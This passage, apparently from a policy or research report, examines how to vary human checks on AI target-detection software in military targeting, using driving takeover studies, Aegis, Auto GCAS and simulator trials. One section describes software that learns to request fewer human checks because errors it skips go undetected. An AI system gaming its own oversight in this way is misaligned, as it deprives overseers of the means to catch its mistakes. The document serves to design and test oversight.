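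Waiting for error statistics delays an increase in oversight. Under the rule, analysts still check a random one in twenty of the detections that may skip re-inspection. If the staff want 50 checked cases before they trust a new estimate of the error rate, they must wait for about 1,000 detections. At an error rate of 10% in the snow, about 95 wrong detections will have passed unchecked by then. The oversight level should therefore rise when snow is reported, before the new error statistics are available.

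The higher level of oversight should also cover targets that have already passed review but that nobody has attacked yet. If 300 of them are waiting for an officer, ten analysts need half an hour to check them, at one minute per target. The officers should not act on those targets until the check is finished.

### How long a person needs to catch up

Most measurements of handover time come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on the subject. They measure the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In a collection of 520 results they cite, the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

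Drivers can steer long before they understand the traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed people videos of a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the layout. According to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, participants needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to reproduce the layout, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' speeds relative to their own. A faster response can also be less safe. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven.

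The average takeover time can also be much shorter than the time the slowest people need. *Secondary Tasks Delay Takeover Time in Automated Vehicles* (Claims Journal, 2017) describes an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over from the automation when nothing was urgent. Suppose nine officers in ten need 40 seconds to regain the picture and the tenth needs three minutes. A one-minute warning would exceed the average of 54 seconds but leave the tenth officer two minutes short.

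Liang and colleagues propose setting the warning time for each case as the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In the experiments they compare, the recommended warnings left an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so most of the warning was for what the driver did after taking control. Drivers may ignore a very early request because they take it for a false alarm. Some real cars warn much too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars that gave about half a second's warning in the situations where they left their lane.

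These figures should not go into a targeting specification. An analyst has to relearn a district and its weather, and there appears to be no published measurement of how long that takes. It probably takes minutes, and longer if a fault that nobody understands caused the handover. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives two examples of slow diagnosis. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. A repair tag hid one indicator light, and the other light had failed. On Apollo 13, the astronauts and ground control took 17 minutes to find the source of their strange readings, although the crew had heard a bang.

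Handover is easier in ground targeting than in driving because the process can usually wait. Detections can sit in a queue, whereas a car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres each second while its driver looks up from a phone. If no weapon is in flight, the software should pause the process first so that people can take as long as they need. Handover time becomes critical when the process continues without them, as it does when an officer has only a few seconds to veto an attack.

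People can also prepare for changes that the staff expect. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* argues that drivers need to take in the situation before they act, and that most research has looked only at single-warning systems. A targeting cell could easily use two stages. If snow is forecast for two o'clock, the supervisor can have analysts start looking through raw images at half past one, then raise the oversight level at two.

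### How a single threshold makes the level flicker

Suppose detections may skip the analyst while the estimated error rate is 2.3% or lower. The staff update the estimate every ten minutes, and it fluctuates because it is based on few checked cases. In this invented series, the third column uses the single threshold. The fourth column starts the full check above 2.3% but ends it only below 1.5%. The last column uses the same two thresholds and keeps the full check on for at least an hour.

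| Time | Estimated error rate | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds and one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 2.1% | Skip | Skip | Skip |
| 10:10 | 2.4% | Check | Check | Check |
| 10:20 | 2.2% | Skip | Check | Check |
| 10:30 | 2.5% | Check | Check | Check |
| 10:40 | 1.4% | Skip | Skip | Check |
| 10:50 | 2.4% | Check | Check | Check |
| 11:00 | 2.2% | Skip | Check | Check |
| 11:10 | 1.9% | Skip | Check | Check |
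| 11:20 | 1.4% | Skip | Skip | Skip |
| 11:30 | 1.3% | Skip | Skip | Skip |

The single threshold changes the oversight level six times in an hour. Three of those changes reduce oversight, so a commander has to confirm one every 20 minutes and will soon do it without thinking. The officers receive targets with different histories from batch to batch, and analysts who need ten minutes to get used to the images lose the task just as they become useful at it.

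Using two thresholds, which engineers call hysteresis, cuts the number of changes to four. Small movements around 2.3% no longer change the oversight level, but the outlying reading of 1.4% at 10:40 still switches the check off for ten minutes. The one-hour minimum also prevents that error and leaves two changes. The gap between the thresholds should be wider than the estimate's usual random movement, and the minimum time should be much longer than people need to catch up.

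Everyone must be free to raise the level of oversight at any moment, even before the minimum time at the lower level has passed. If there are several levels, the rule can require at least an hour at each one before a further reduction.

Keeping the oversight level more stable takes more of the analysts' time. With 100 detections every ten minutes, the single threshold lets 700 of the 1,000 detections skip the check, and the most stable version lets 300 skip it. Checking the additional 400 takes ten analysts 40 minutes. An enemy could add to this workload by showing one convincing decoy an hour, which would keep the full check in force all day. If the analysts cannot sustain that, the force has to narrow the search.

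### A simulated hour of planning

In the snow example, someone changes the oversight level in steps. A system can also adjust authority continuously, which might seem to avoid sudden handovers. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a team of one human and one AI system that works this way. They used system dynamics, which describes a situation as a set of quantities that raise or lower one another. Their model has six of these quantities.

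| Quantity | Starting value | What raises it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expertise (H) | 0.50 | Feedback from the AI | Mental workload |
| AI competence (A) | 0.40 | Feedback from the human | Uncertainty in the environment |
| Shared situation awareness (S) | 0.25 | Exchange of updates | Gaps in what each observes |
| Trust in the AI (T) | 0.40 | Good performance by the AI compared with the human | Poorly justified recommendations |
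| AI authority (U) | 0.20 | Trust and shared awareness | Uncertainty in the environment |
| Mental workload (C) | 0.30 | Incoming tasks | Work that the AI takes over |

In the scenario, a force plans a cyber attack on an air-defence network in a coastal city. The attack would disable the network's servers for 60 minutes so that aircraft could get in, but it might also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping. The human and the AI have an hour to assess whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Uncertainty (σ) is 0.35, which the paper calls elevated.

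The equation for the AI's authority is:

change in U = 0.45 × T + 0.35 × S − 0.25 × σ

With the starting values, the first step is:

0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18

Authority therefore rises from the start, although uncertainty is already high. Even poor shared awareness adds exactly as much as uncertainty subtracts, so the increase comes from trust. The paper says authority "must fall whenever uncertainty spikes", but these weights do not produce that policy. If uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, even its maximum would subtract only 0.25, while trust and awareness add 0.2675.

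For about the first half hour of the simulation, expertise, competence and shared awareness rise, authority grows slowly, and workload stays below overload. The score that compares military advantage with civilian harm is slightly positive. Then trust collapses faster than the oversight loop can reduce the AI's autonomy, the model withdraws authority abruptly, and the score turns negative. The score is positive for 44% of the hour, or about 26 minutes, and Maathuis and Cools treat this result as a reason to delay, abandon or redo the plan.

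The equation helps to explain why the reduction comes so late. If shared awareness stays at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, the AI's authority keeps growing as long as trust is above zero, so it is highest when trust is almost zero. The equation alone can't produce the sudden withdrawal unless awareness also collapses or trust becomes negative. Another part of the model probably contributes, perhaps the cap on autonomy that the paper mentions.

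The workload equation does not match its description. It is:

change in C = θ₁ × task rate − θ₂ × (1 − U)

Maathuis and Cools describe the second term as the relief from handing work to the AI. But the equation subtracts θ₂ × (1 − U), and 1 − U is the share of work the human still does. Suppose the first term and θ₂ are both 0.5. When the AI's authority, U, is 0.20, workload changes by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. When U is 0.80, it changes by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so workload grows faster when the AI does more. Subtracting θ₂ × U instead would reverse the two results and match the description.

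The sign error may exist only in the printed equation and not in the program. It matters because the model has a safety loop that cuts the AI's authority when workload passes a threshold. In the printed version, that cut reduces the human's workload. With the sign corrected, it would give an overloaded person more work. The loop also tries to reduce incoming tasks, but it would protect the person only if that reduction outweighed the added work. The description of the loop gives no lower threshold for restoring authority, so a workload close to the threshold could make the AI's authority switch repeatedly between levels.

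These results come from a model whose designers chose its parameters, not from a trial with operators, and other weights would give a figure other than 44%. The model's score also makes military advantage depend partly on how much authority the AI has, so withdrawing that authority lowers the advantage, although disabling an air-defence network is worth the same whoever drafts the plan. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the model is useful because it reproduces the behaviour expected from doctrine. That makes it a reasonable way to look for bad combinations of delays and weights before a trial, but it is not evidence of how a real team would behave. A targeting cell would do better to tie the oversight level to measured errors than to trust, which may stay high until something has gone badly wrong.

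### Aegis and the F-16

The US Navy's Aegis air-defence system connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles, and its crew decides how much of an engagement runs automatically. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy group's paper, lists Aegis and Patriot among the systems that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, explains that operators enter "doctrine statements", which define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for ships' combat-system manuals, distinguishes manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation, and describes doctrine that people enter by hand to adjust and select the system's automated reactions.

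In the Aegis combat system, operators usually choose the weapon while computers calculate when and where to intercept, according to NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains its ships. The whole process takes seconds, and Aegis automates critical tasks when speed is essential.

Aegis teaming is adaptable, since the crew writes the statements and switches them on. Once a statement is active, however, two objects that appear a second apart can get different amounts of human attention, because only one of them meets the conditions. Deciding before the attack largely avoids the problem of handover time, because the crew has time to think and nobody has to take over in the last ten seconds.

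But the crew also has to predict what else might meet a statement's conditions. A statement that is safe over empty ocean could apply to a friendly aircraft near an airfield. It should expire when the ship leaves the area or after a fixed time, and the crew should be able to see which objects on the radar would currently trigger it. When people lose track of an active mode, the system can fire unintentionally, as the Patriot battery did when its launchers came to ready.

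The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can take control from the pilot to prevent a crash. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. *Point Of Recovery*, in the US Air Force's Airman Magazine, describes how the system prompts the pilot when a crash is likely. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at five times the force of gravity and then hands back control. It did this for a student who had passed out in a tight turn and was less than four seconds from hitting the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system acts at the last instant and the pilot can override it.

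Engineers built the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) because warnings alone were not enough. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, argued that another large reduction in accidents would require a system that automatically flies the aircraft out of danger. Test flights produced 1,670 automatic climbs without a failure. If the tests resembled real flying, the failure rate is very probably below 0.2%. Tal Galor, who heads Lockheed Martin Israel, cites a count of at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved (JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*). The US Navy is also about to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers (Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*).

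Its success depends on the problem being unusually easy to automate. The ground is stationary and is not concealed or disguised, and physics determines where the aircraft will be in two seconds. Rolling upright and climbing is the right response to almost every emergency. An unnecessary climb spoils a manoeuvre but rarely hurts anyone, and the pilot notices the mistake immediately. The pilot also regains control within seconds and so has little to catch up on.

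Targeting lacks these advantages. The targeting cell has no map of where civilians will be later in the day, and an enemy will disguise lorries as tanks or tanks as lorries. The right action differs from one target to the next. A mistaken strike cannot be undone, and the cell may never learn that it was a mistake.

The order of the F-16 system's requirements is still worth copying. The system must first do no harm, then avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions, even though the Air Force bought it to prevent them. For attacks on the ground, the equivalent of the automatic climb is an automatic hold. If nobody responds, the software stops the target from moving forward in the targeting process and returns control to people. An unnecessary hold is more harmful than an unnecessary climb because it can let a launcher escape or leave friendly troops under fire, but people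 can correct it. A system that attacks when nobody responds also takes control, but a mistaken attack cannot be undone.

### What the screen must show

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, collects proposals for what an interface should do as weapons become more autonomous. According to these proposals, it should show the automation's state, including its mode and operating limits, and help people through mode changes. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the study quotes, also called for traceable feedback on system status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

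For a change of oversight level, this comes down to four pieces of information. The examples are for the snow.

| Information | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Current level | Analysts check every detection, since 14:00 | An officer assumes that the morning's level still applies |
| Reason for the change | Snow since 13:00, with no checked cases in snow; returns to the old level only if the commander agrees | People dismiss the change as a fault, or reverse it too early |
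| Pending items | 300 targets passed without an analyst's check and are on hold; no weapons in flight | Someone attacks a target that passed under the old level |
| Safe state | If no analyst accepts the queue by 14:05, everything stays on hold and the supervisor gets a call | Each person thinks that someone else has taken over |

Both the analysts and the officers who authorise strikes need to know when the oversight level changes. The new level should appear next to each target as well as on the cell's main screen, because an officer in another headquarters may never see that screen.

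Pressing an "accept" button shows that an analyst is present, but not that they understand the situation. In the driving studies, people could act within three seconds but needed many more seconds to understand the traffic. A better check would be to have the analyst look at one of the new images and say what it contains before any label appears. This takes perhaps a minute, and the targets are on hold during that time anyway.

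When the oversight level changes, the screen should show a short reason, with the evidence behind it one click away. Puscas reports that many specialists think a tidy display merely hides a system's complexity from its users. But a complex display can mislead them. Puscas writes that on the USS Vincennes, which had the Aegis combat system, the information on screen was overly complex and gave the impression that an Iranian airliner was descending towards the ship. She blames too much trust in the system, whereas Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of a crew rejecting correct output. On either account, the crew did not get a true picture from the equipment in time.

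An expert told Puscas that command centres are often quiet until something suddenly happens, and that people then struggle to understand the situation however good the interface is. Designers should therefore assume that sometimes nobody will take over in time, which makes the safe state the most important of the four entries.

On the ground, the safe state before launch is to hold. After launch, it is to abort the attack if the weapon allows it. The weapon must be able to abort without a working link, since jamming may be why nobody answered. The hold should also survive a software restart, which could otherwise release 300 targets at once.

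Air defence has no equally safe state, because a crew that holds fire may die. The commander has to decide beforehand what the system does about each kind of threat if no one responds. Over an empty desert, it could fire automatically at anything on a ballistic path and hold fire on anything that flies like an aircraft. An anti-radiation missile can resemble an aircraft on radar, so this rule puts the crew in some danger to protect friendly pilots. The crew should know this before the shift begins.

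## Testing and monitoring the arrangement

A rule for changing the oversight level can let through more errors than a fixed check, even if the rule seems sensible. Researchers have compared adaptive and fixed schemes in simulators, but no published comparison appears to involve analysts reviewing images of possible targets. The existing experiments are most useful for showing which comparisons a force should ask for.

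### What the experiments compared

Help from software may improve an operator's performance whenever it arrives, so an experiment that tests whether timing matters has to compare adaptive help with the same help at fixed or random times. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) compared it with help at a fixed time in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*. Sixteen paid young adults ran a simulated reconnaissance with one drone and one ground robot. In each five-minute mission they identified 20 targets, dealt with seven stops by the robot, answered radio messages and pressed a key whenever an icon moved on a map.

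In the static condition, target-recognition software took over identification halfway through each mission. In the adaptive condition, it took over at that point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon movements. After the halfway point, participants noticed 42.9% of the movements with static help and 57.8% with adaptive help. They rated their workload at 32.5 out of 100 with static help and 23.8 with adaptive help. The paper reports the improvement in noticing movements as 54% in one place and 34% in another, but an increase from 42.9% to 57.8% is an improvement of about 35%.

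Adaptation can't explain why the average score was 14.9 percentage points higher in the adaptive condition, because the software came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as in the static ones. The four missions without it would have needed scores about 238 points higher to produce that difference, which is impossible. The difference also remained when the analysis left out the participants who had gone without the software. It could be due to chance, to what the participants expected or to some difference in procedure that the paper does not describe. The experiment does support the simpler conclusion that people noticed more movements with the software than without it, since they noticed only 22.6% when they did everything themselves.

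Wilson and Russell's 2007 experiment, which Parasuraman and colleagues cite, had a better control because it also tested aid given at random times. While operators worked on a simulated drone task, software estimated their mental workload from physiological signals and gave them aid when their workload was high. Operators did better with this aid than with random aid or none, and the gain was larger when the experimenters set the trigger separately for each operator. Timing can therefore matter when the purpose is to relieve a busy person.

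The newest work uses STAR-SKY, a flight simulator that Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues describe in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (2026). Participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter on a mission to strike ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid no-fly zones and anti-aircraft missiles. They flew it without assistance, with a simple autopilot that they switched on themselves, and with an AI system that recommended that it take over control of altitude and heading. Participants could accept or reject each recommendation.

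| Average result | No assistance | Autopilot | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64.4% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Missed strikes | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

The paper gives no sample size or significance test. The smallest sample that fits the averages is eight flights per mode, or four people flying each mode twice. With three targets per flight, they would have missed 8, 3 and 2 strikes out of 24, a difference of only one strike between the autopilot and the AI recommendations. If the flights took place in the order the paper lists them, participants had the most practice when they flew with the AI system. Unlike the autopilot, the AI system could also take the aircraft to its next goal, so the comparison can't separate the effect of adaptation from that of a more capable aid. STAR-SKY has another mode in which the AI system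 takes control according to preset criteria, but the published results don't cover it.

Other experiments have looked at whether people keep control of morally serious decisions. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, an exploratory study by van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), experienced ambulance nurses shared triage decisions with a software agent during a simulated pandemic with too few beds for all the patients. The study used three divisions of work that gave the agent different amounts of autonomy. The nurses felt in control when the consequences of a decision appeared quickly, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences appeared late. They rarely used the agent's explanations during the task, although they called them useful afterwards.

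The consequences of a targeting decision often appear late, and the analyst may never hear of them. Giving analysts their results after every image in a trial could therefore make them more careful than they would be on duty.

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) followed this up with a triage experiment in which every participant tried each division of work. Participants had more control and followed the medical guidelines more closely when the agent advised them, or took only the patients they assigned to it, than when it handled every patient alone on prior instructions. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* reports an experiment closer to an adaptive rule, in which 72 participants fought simulated fires with software that kept the less sensitive decisions and passed the more sensitive ones to a person. Trust, agreement and human control were higher with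 a less autonomous version of the software. These results favour keeping people involved, but they don't show that changing the division of work during a task is better than the best fixed division.

Only Wilson and Russell's experiment had a random-timing control. The static help in the 2009 experiment is the closest to an always-on control, but it was on for only half of each mission. The 2009 experiment's participants were paid volunteers, and the triage study's were nurses. Paul and colleagues do not say whether their participants were military pilots. Experiments on automation bias have used West Point cadets and Israeli military personnel, but the experimenters did not change the oversight level.

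None of these tasks closely resembles real targeting. The reconnaissance and flying missions lasted five to ten minutes rather than a whole night shift, and no enemy was trying to fool the recognition software. The drone and flying experiments measured how much the software relieved the operator, not how many of its mistakes the operator caught.

### Comparing with the best fixed scheme

A force will have to run its own trial, and the result will depend heavily on what it compares the adaptive scheme with. Suppose a system makes 1,000 detections on a clear morning, 10 of them wrong, and another 1,000 on a snowy afternoon, 200 of them wrong. An analyst catches 80% of the errors in a one-minute check and 90% in a two-minute check.

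| Scheme | Analysts' time (minutes) | Errors passed to the officers |
|---|---|---|
| No analyst check | 0 | 210 |
| Check a random half of the detections all day | 1,000 | 126 |
| Check everything all day | 2,000 | 42 |
| Check only in the snow | 1,000 | 50 |
| Check only in the snow, for two minutes each | 2,000 | 30 |

Checking only in the snow stops 76 more errors than random checks that take the same time, and this difference is the benefit of choosing when to check. A developer who compares it with no check at all can claim that it stops 160. It still lets through eight more errors than a full check all day, so a force whose analysts have time for the full check should keep the full check.

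The two-minute version takes as much of the analysts' time as the full check and lets through 12 fewer errors. But analysts can't use spare minutes from the morning in the afternoon. The force would have to schedule the morning's analysts for the afternoon instead, which it can do only if someone forecasts the snow.

The advantage also disappears quickly if the level changes late. If the afternoon lasts five hours, 40 errors occur each hour, and the two-minute check would catch 36 of them. When the checks start an hour late, the number of missed errors rises from 30 to 66, compared with 42 for the fixed check. A 20-minute delay is enough to cancel the benefit.

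The fixed scheme in the trial should therefore be the best one that the same staff could run. Its crew should have screens as good as the adaptive crew's and just as much practice, and testers should also try a version of the scheme that limits the number of detections entering the queue. To build the random-timing control, they can record when the oversight level changes in one crew's adaptive session and impose the same changes at the same times on a second crew working on different images. The second crew gets as many changes and about as much checking, but the timing is unrelated to the conditions it faces.

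Testers should report errors caught, errors passed, time and workload separately, because a combined score can hide a dangerous trade-off. The score might stay the same if a scheme halves the analysts' workload but doubles the errors passed. The number of errors caught can also rise simply because the software makes more errors. Testers should measure time from the detection to the officer's decision, since faster checks by the analysts may only lengthen the officers' queue. They also need to count the correct detections that analysts reject.

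Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest measures of human control that a trial could add. They ask participants afterwards about particular moments, for example whether they had enough time and information, and have experts judge whether the team followed the guidelines. They treat the second measure as weak evidence, since a team can follow the guidelines by luck. For example, an officer who approves ten valid targets without looking at them would score perfectly.

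### Bad days and changes of level

The trial should cover all four combinations of a good or poor system with a fit or tired crew, because an average over ordinary days gives little information about the days when people most need the check. To make the system perform poorly, testers can use decoys, terrain and seasons that the developers left out of training, and objects that fit none of the classifier's classes. The decoy designers should come from outside the team that built the classifier, and they should know how the rule works, because an enemy may learn it too. Testers should use tired crews near the end of a real night shift rather than ask rested crews to imagine being tired.

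Tests should sometimes include software errors that follow a pattern. In *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a student thesis that also used simulated triage, participants worked with either a biased or an unbiased agent that gave no explanations, and those with the biased agent did not correct for its bias. In a targeting trial, testers could set the software to consistently mistake one type of farm lorry for a military vehicle and measure how long the crew takes to notice.

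Varying the automation's reliability also helps testers compare schemes in which the system changes the level of human control with schemes in which the human does. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues did this in two experiments, reported in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. Participants had to detect failures of an automated system whose reliability was high or low, while a separate tracking task switched between automatic and manual control. A targeting trial could use the same images to compare a scheme in which a supervisor raises the oversight level with one in which software does.

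The number of known errors determines how much a trial can show. To tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 60%, testers need roughly 80 known errors in each condition, and more if a few analysts do all the reviews. Three schemes and four combinations of system and crew make 12 conditions, or 960 errors. If one detection in ten is wrong, the trial needs 9,600 detections, which analysts could check in 160 hours at one minute each. With a good system that errs once in a hundred detections, each condition would need 8,000 detections. Testers could shorten the trial by adding errors, but people look harder when errors are common, so at least one long session should have a realistic error rate.

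Changes of level need a separate test, because the level stays the same for most of a session. Paul and colleagues propose recording warnings before a transition and the percentage of takeovers. For a targeting cell, more useful measures are the delay between the first snow and the move to the higher level, the errors that get through during that delay, and the time analysts need to return to their usual catch rate. Testers can also stop an officer without warning and ask which checks the target on the screen has had. A wrong answer is a sign of mode confusion, even if the officer's decision was right.

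Some trials should include changes that go badly. For example, snow and a report of decoys might arrive within five minutes of each other, the link to the analysts might fail, or the software might restart while 300 targets are on hold. Testers should write down in advance which results would lead them to reject the adaptive scheme. A reasonable standard is that it must not let through more errors than the best fixed scheme in any of the four combinations, since good results in clear weather do not protect people in areas covered by snow.

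### A rejected vehicle that comes back

Some failures will not appear in a trial unless someone thinks of them first. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025), by engineers at the British firm Synoptix, offers a method for finding them while a system is still being designed. It treats the human and the machine as two loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The loops may run at very different speeds, and many failures arise where one passes something to the other.

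The method has five steps. Engineers draw the activities of each person and machine in parallel lanes, mark every point where information crosses between lanes, and ask standard questions about each crossing. These questions cover both users and machines, such as whether people use an output as the designer intended and whether a small change in a machine's input causes a large change in its output. Engineers then turn the general failures into specific ones and trace their causes and effects through the diagram. The paper illustrates the method with an imaginary landing scheduler for an airport but reports no trial of whether engineers find more hazards this way.

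In the cell that looks for vehicles, one handoff occurs when the analyst's rejection of a detection goes back to the software. Suppose that at 14:02 an analyst rejects an excavator that the software has labelled "tank". At 14:10 a drone photographs the same field again. Because the software treats each image separately, it creates a new detection with a new number.

Asking about intended use reveals the fault. The analyst meant that this object is not a tank, but the software recorded only that this detection was wrong. The software therefore nominates a rejected object again as if nobody had seen it. The cause is upstream, in a database that stores detections rather than objects. Downstream, if the rule lets high-scoring detections skip the analyst, the new detection has only a one in twenty chance of being randomly checked before it reaches an officer, who cannot see the earlier rejection.

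This hazard remains even when a person checks every detection. If the drone photographs the excavator six times and each review has an independent 80% chance of rejecting it, the chance that at least one review lets it through is about 74% (1 − 0.8^6). A faster machine loop creates more detections to review, and so more chances for a human mistake.

The software should instead link detections of the same object and hold any repeat of a rejected detection. A second analyst could release it after seeing the earlier rejection and any new evidence. However, a real tank might park where the excavator stood, and the software might then hold its detection as a repeat. The trial should include both an excavator that stays and a tank that replaces it.

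### Finding errors that nobody reviewed

A successful trial shows only that the arrangement worked with the images, crews and decoys used in it, so the force has to keep measuring once the arrangement is in use. Analysts' corrections are the easiest figures to collect, but they cover only the detections that analysts review. Suppose 700 of 1,000 detections skip the analysts, and 15 of those are wrong. Of the other 300, 85 are wrong, and the analysts correct 68. Now suppose the enemy puts out decoys that score very highly, and 200 of the 700 skipped detections are wrong. The analysts still make 68 corrections, so a chart of corrections shows no change. Officers may notice some of the decoys, but nobody checks the detections after them.

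Lowrance and colleagues propose that software could learn from past corrections how much checking to request. A further weakness of this proposal is that when the software skips a check and nobody later catches the error, the skip is recorded as a success. If the software is also penalized for requesting checks that turn out to be unnecessary, it will learn to request fewer. Better analysts would not solve this, because they never see the detections whose checks were skipped.

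The remedy is a random audit of the skipped detections. If auditors check one in 20, each error they find represents about 20 among all the skipped detections, and any software that learns from the results should count it 20 times. Small audits give very rough estimates. With 700 skipped detections, the auditors would check 35. If they found one error, the best estimate would be 20 errors in total, but the true number could be from one to about 100.

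Over 20 such batches, the auditors would examine 700 detections. If they found seven errors, the estimated error rate would be 1% and the true rate would probably be below 2.1%, which is within the 2.3% limit for the invented queue. But if the auditors miss one error in five, the upper figure rises to about 2.6%, above the limit. Auditors should therefore have more time than the analysts, and evidence from another sensor or a later image. The batches must also come from similar conditions, because low error rates on 19 clear days can hide a high rate on one snowy day.

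Supervisors insert known false detections among the real ones to measure how well people review. Inserted items can also test the rest of the arrangement. A supervisor might insert an image with a forbidden camera angle to see whether the rule sends it to an analyst, or a rejected object to see whether the software holds it. Before each exercise, the force should check that the software reliably removes the test items.

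Larwood and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual patterns in what operators accept. Suppose one detection in ten is wrong and an analyst normally catches 80% of the errors. The analyst should reject about 8% of the images, and the chance of accepting 60 in a row is about 0.7%. A supervisor who sees such a run should talk to the analyst. If only one detection in a hundred is wrong, the same analyst will accept 60 in a row about 62% of the time, so the run is very weak evidence of a problem.

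The log needs to record each change of oversight level and the reason for it. It also needs an entry for every detection that skipped review, with the original image, so that auditors have something to examine. The log can also show whether the safeguards are working. If a commander has confirmed all of the last 200 reductions in oversight within seconds, the confirmation has probably become a formality. If the level regularly rises an hour after the weather changes, the cell is passing errors during that hour, even if its average performance is good.

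### Returning to a fixed check

Some findings should end the adaptive arrangement until someone has investigated them. The approving authority should list them before the first use, because a cell under pressure will find reasons to continue. For the vehicle detections, the list could include the following:

- The audits no longer rule out an error rate above the limit, or there have been none in the current conditions.
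- The developers have changed the classifier or the rule, and nobody has repeated the trial.
- An officer or analyst has acted on a wrong belief about the current level.
- The log has a gap, or nobody can explain a change of level.
- A strike or near miss involved a target that had skipped a check.

After any of these, analysts check every detection, and the cell limits new detections to the number they can handle. Ten analysts who each take a minute per detection can check 600 an hour, so the cell has to shrink the search area until the software produces no more than that. Any supervisor should be able to order the return to the fixed check, but only the authority that approved the rule should be able to lift the check.

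Crews need to practise working without the adaptive rule. Using the full human check for one day each month would keep the analysts ready to return to it and show whether the cell can still do the work that way. In air defence, a full human check may be impossible during a missile attack, so the crew should return to a fixed setting that it has tested and rehearsed for each type of threat.
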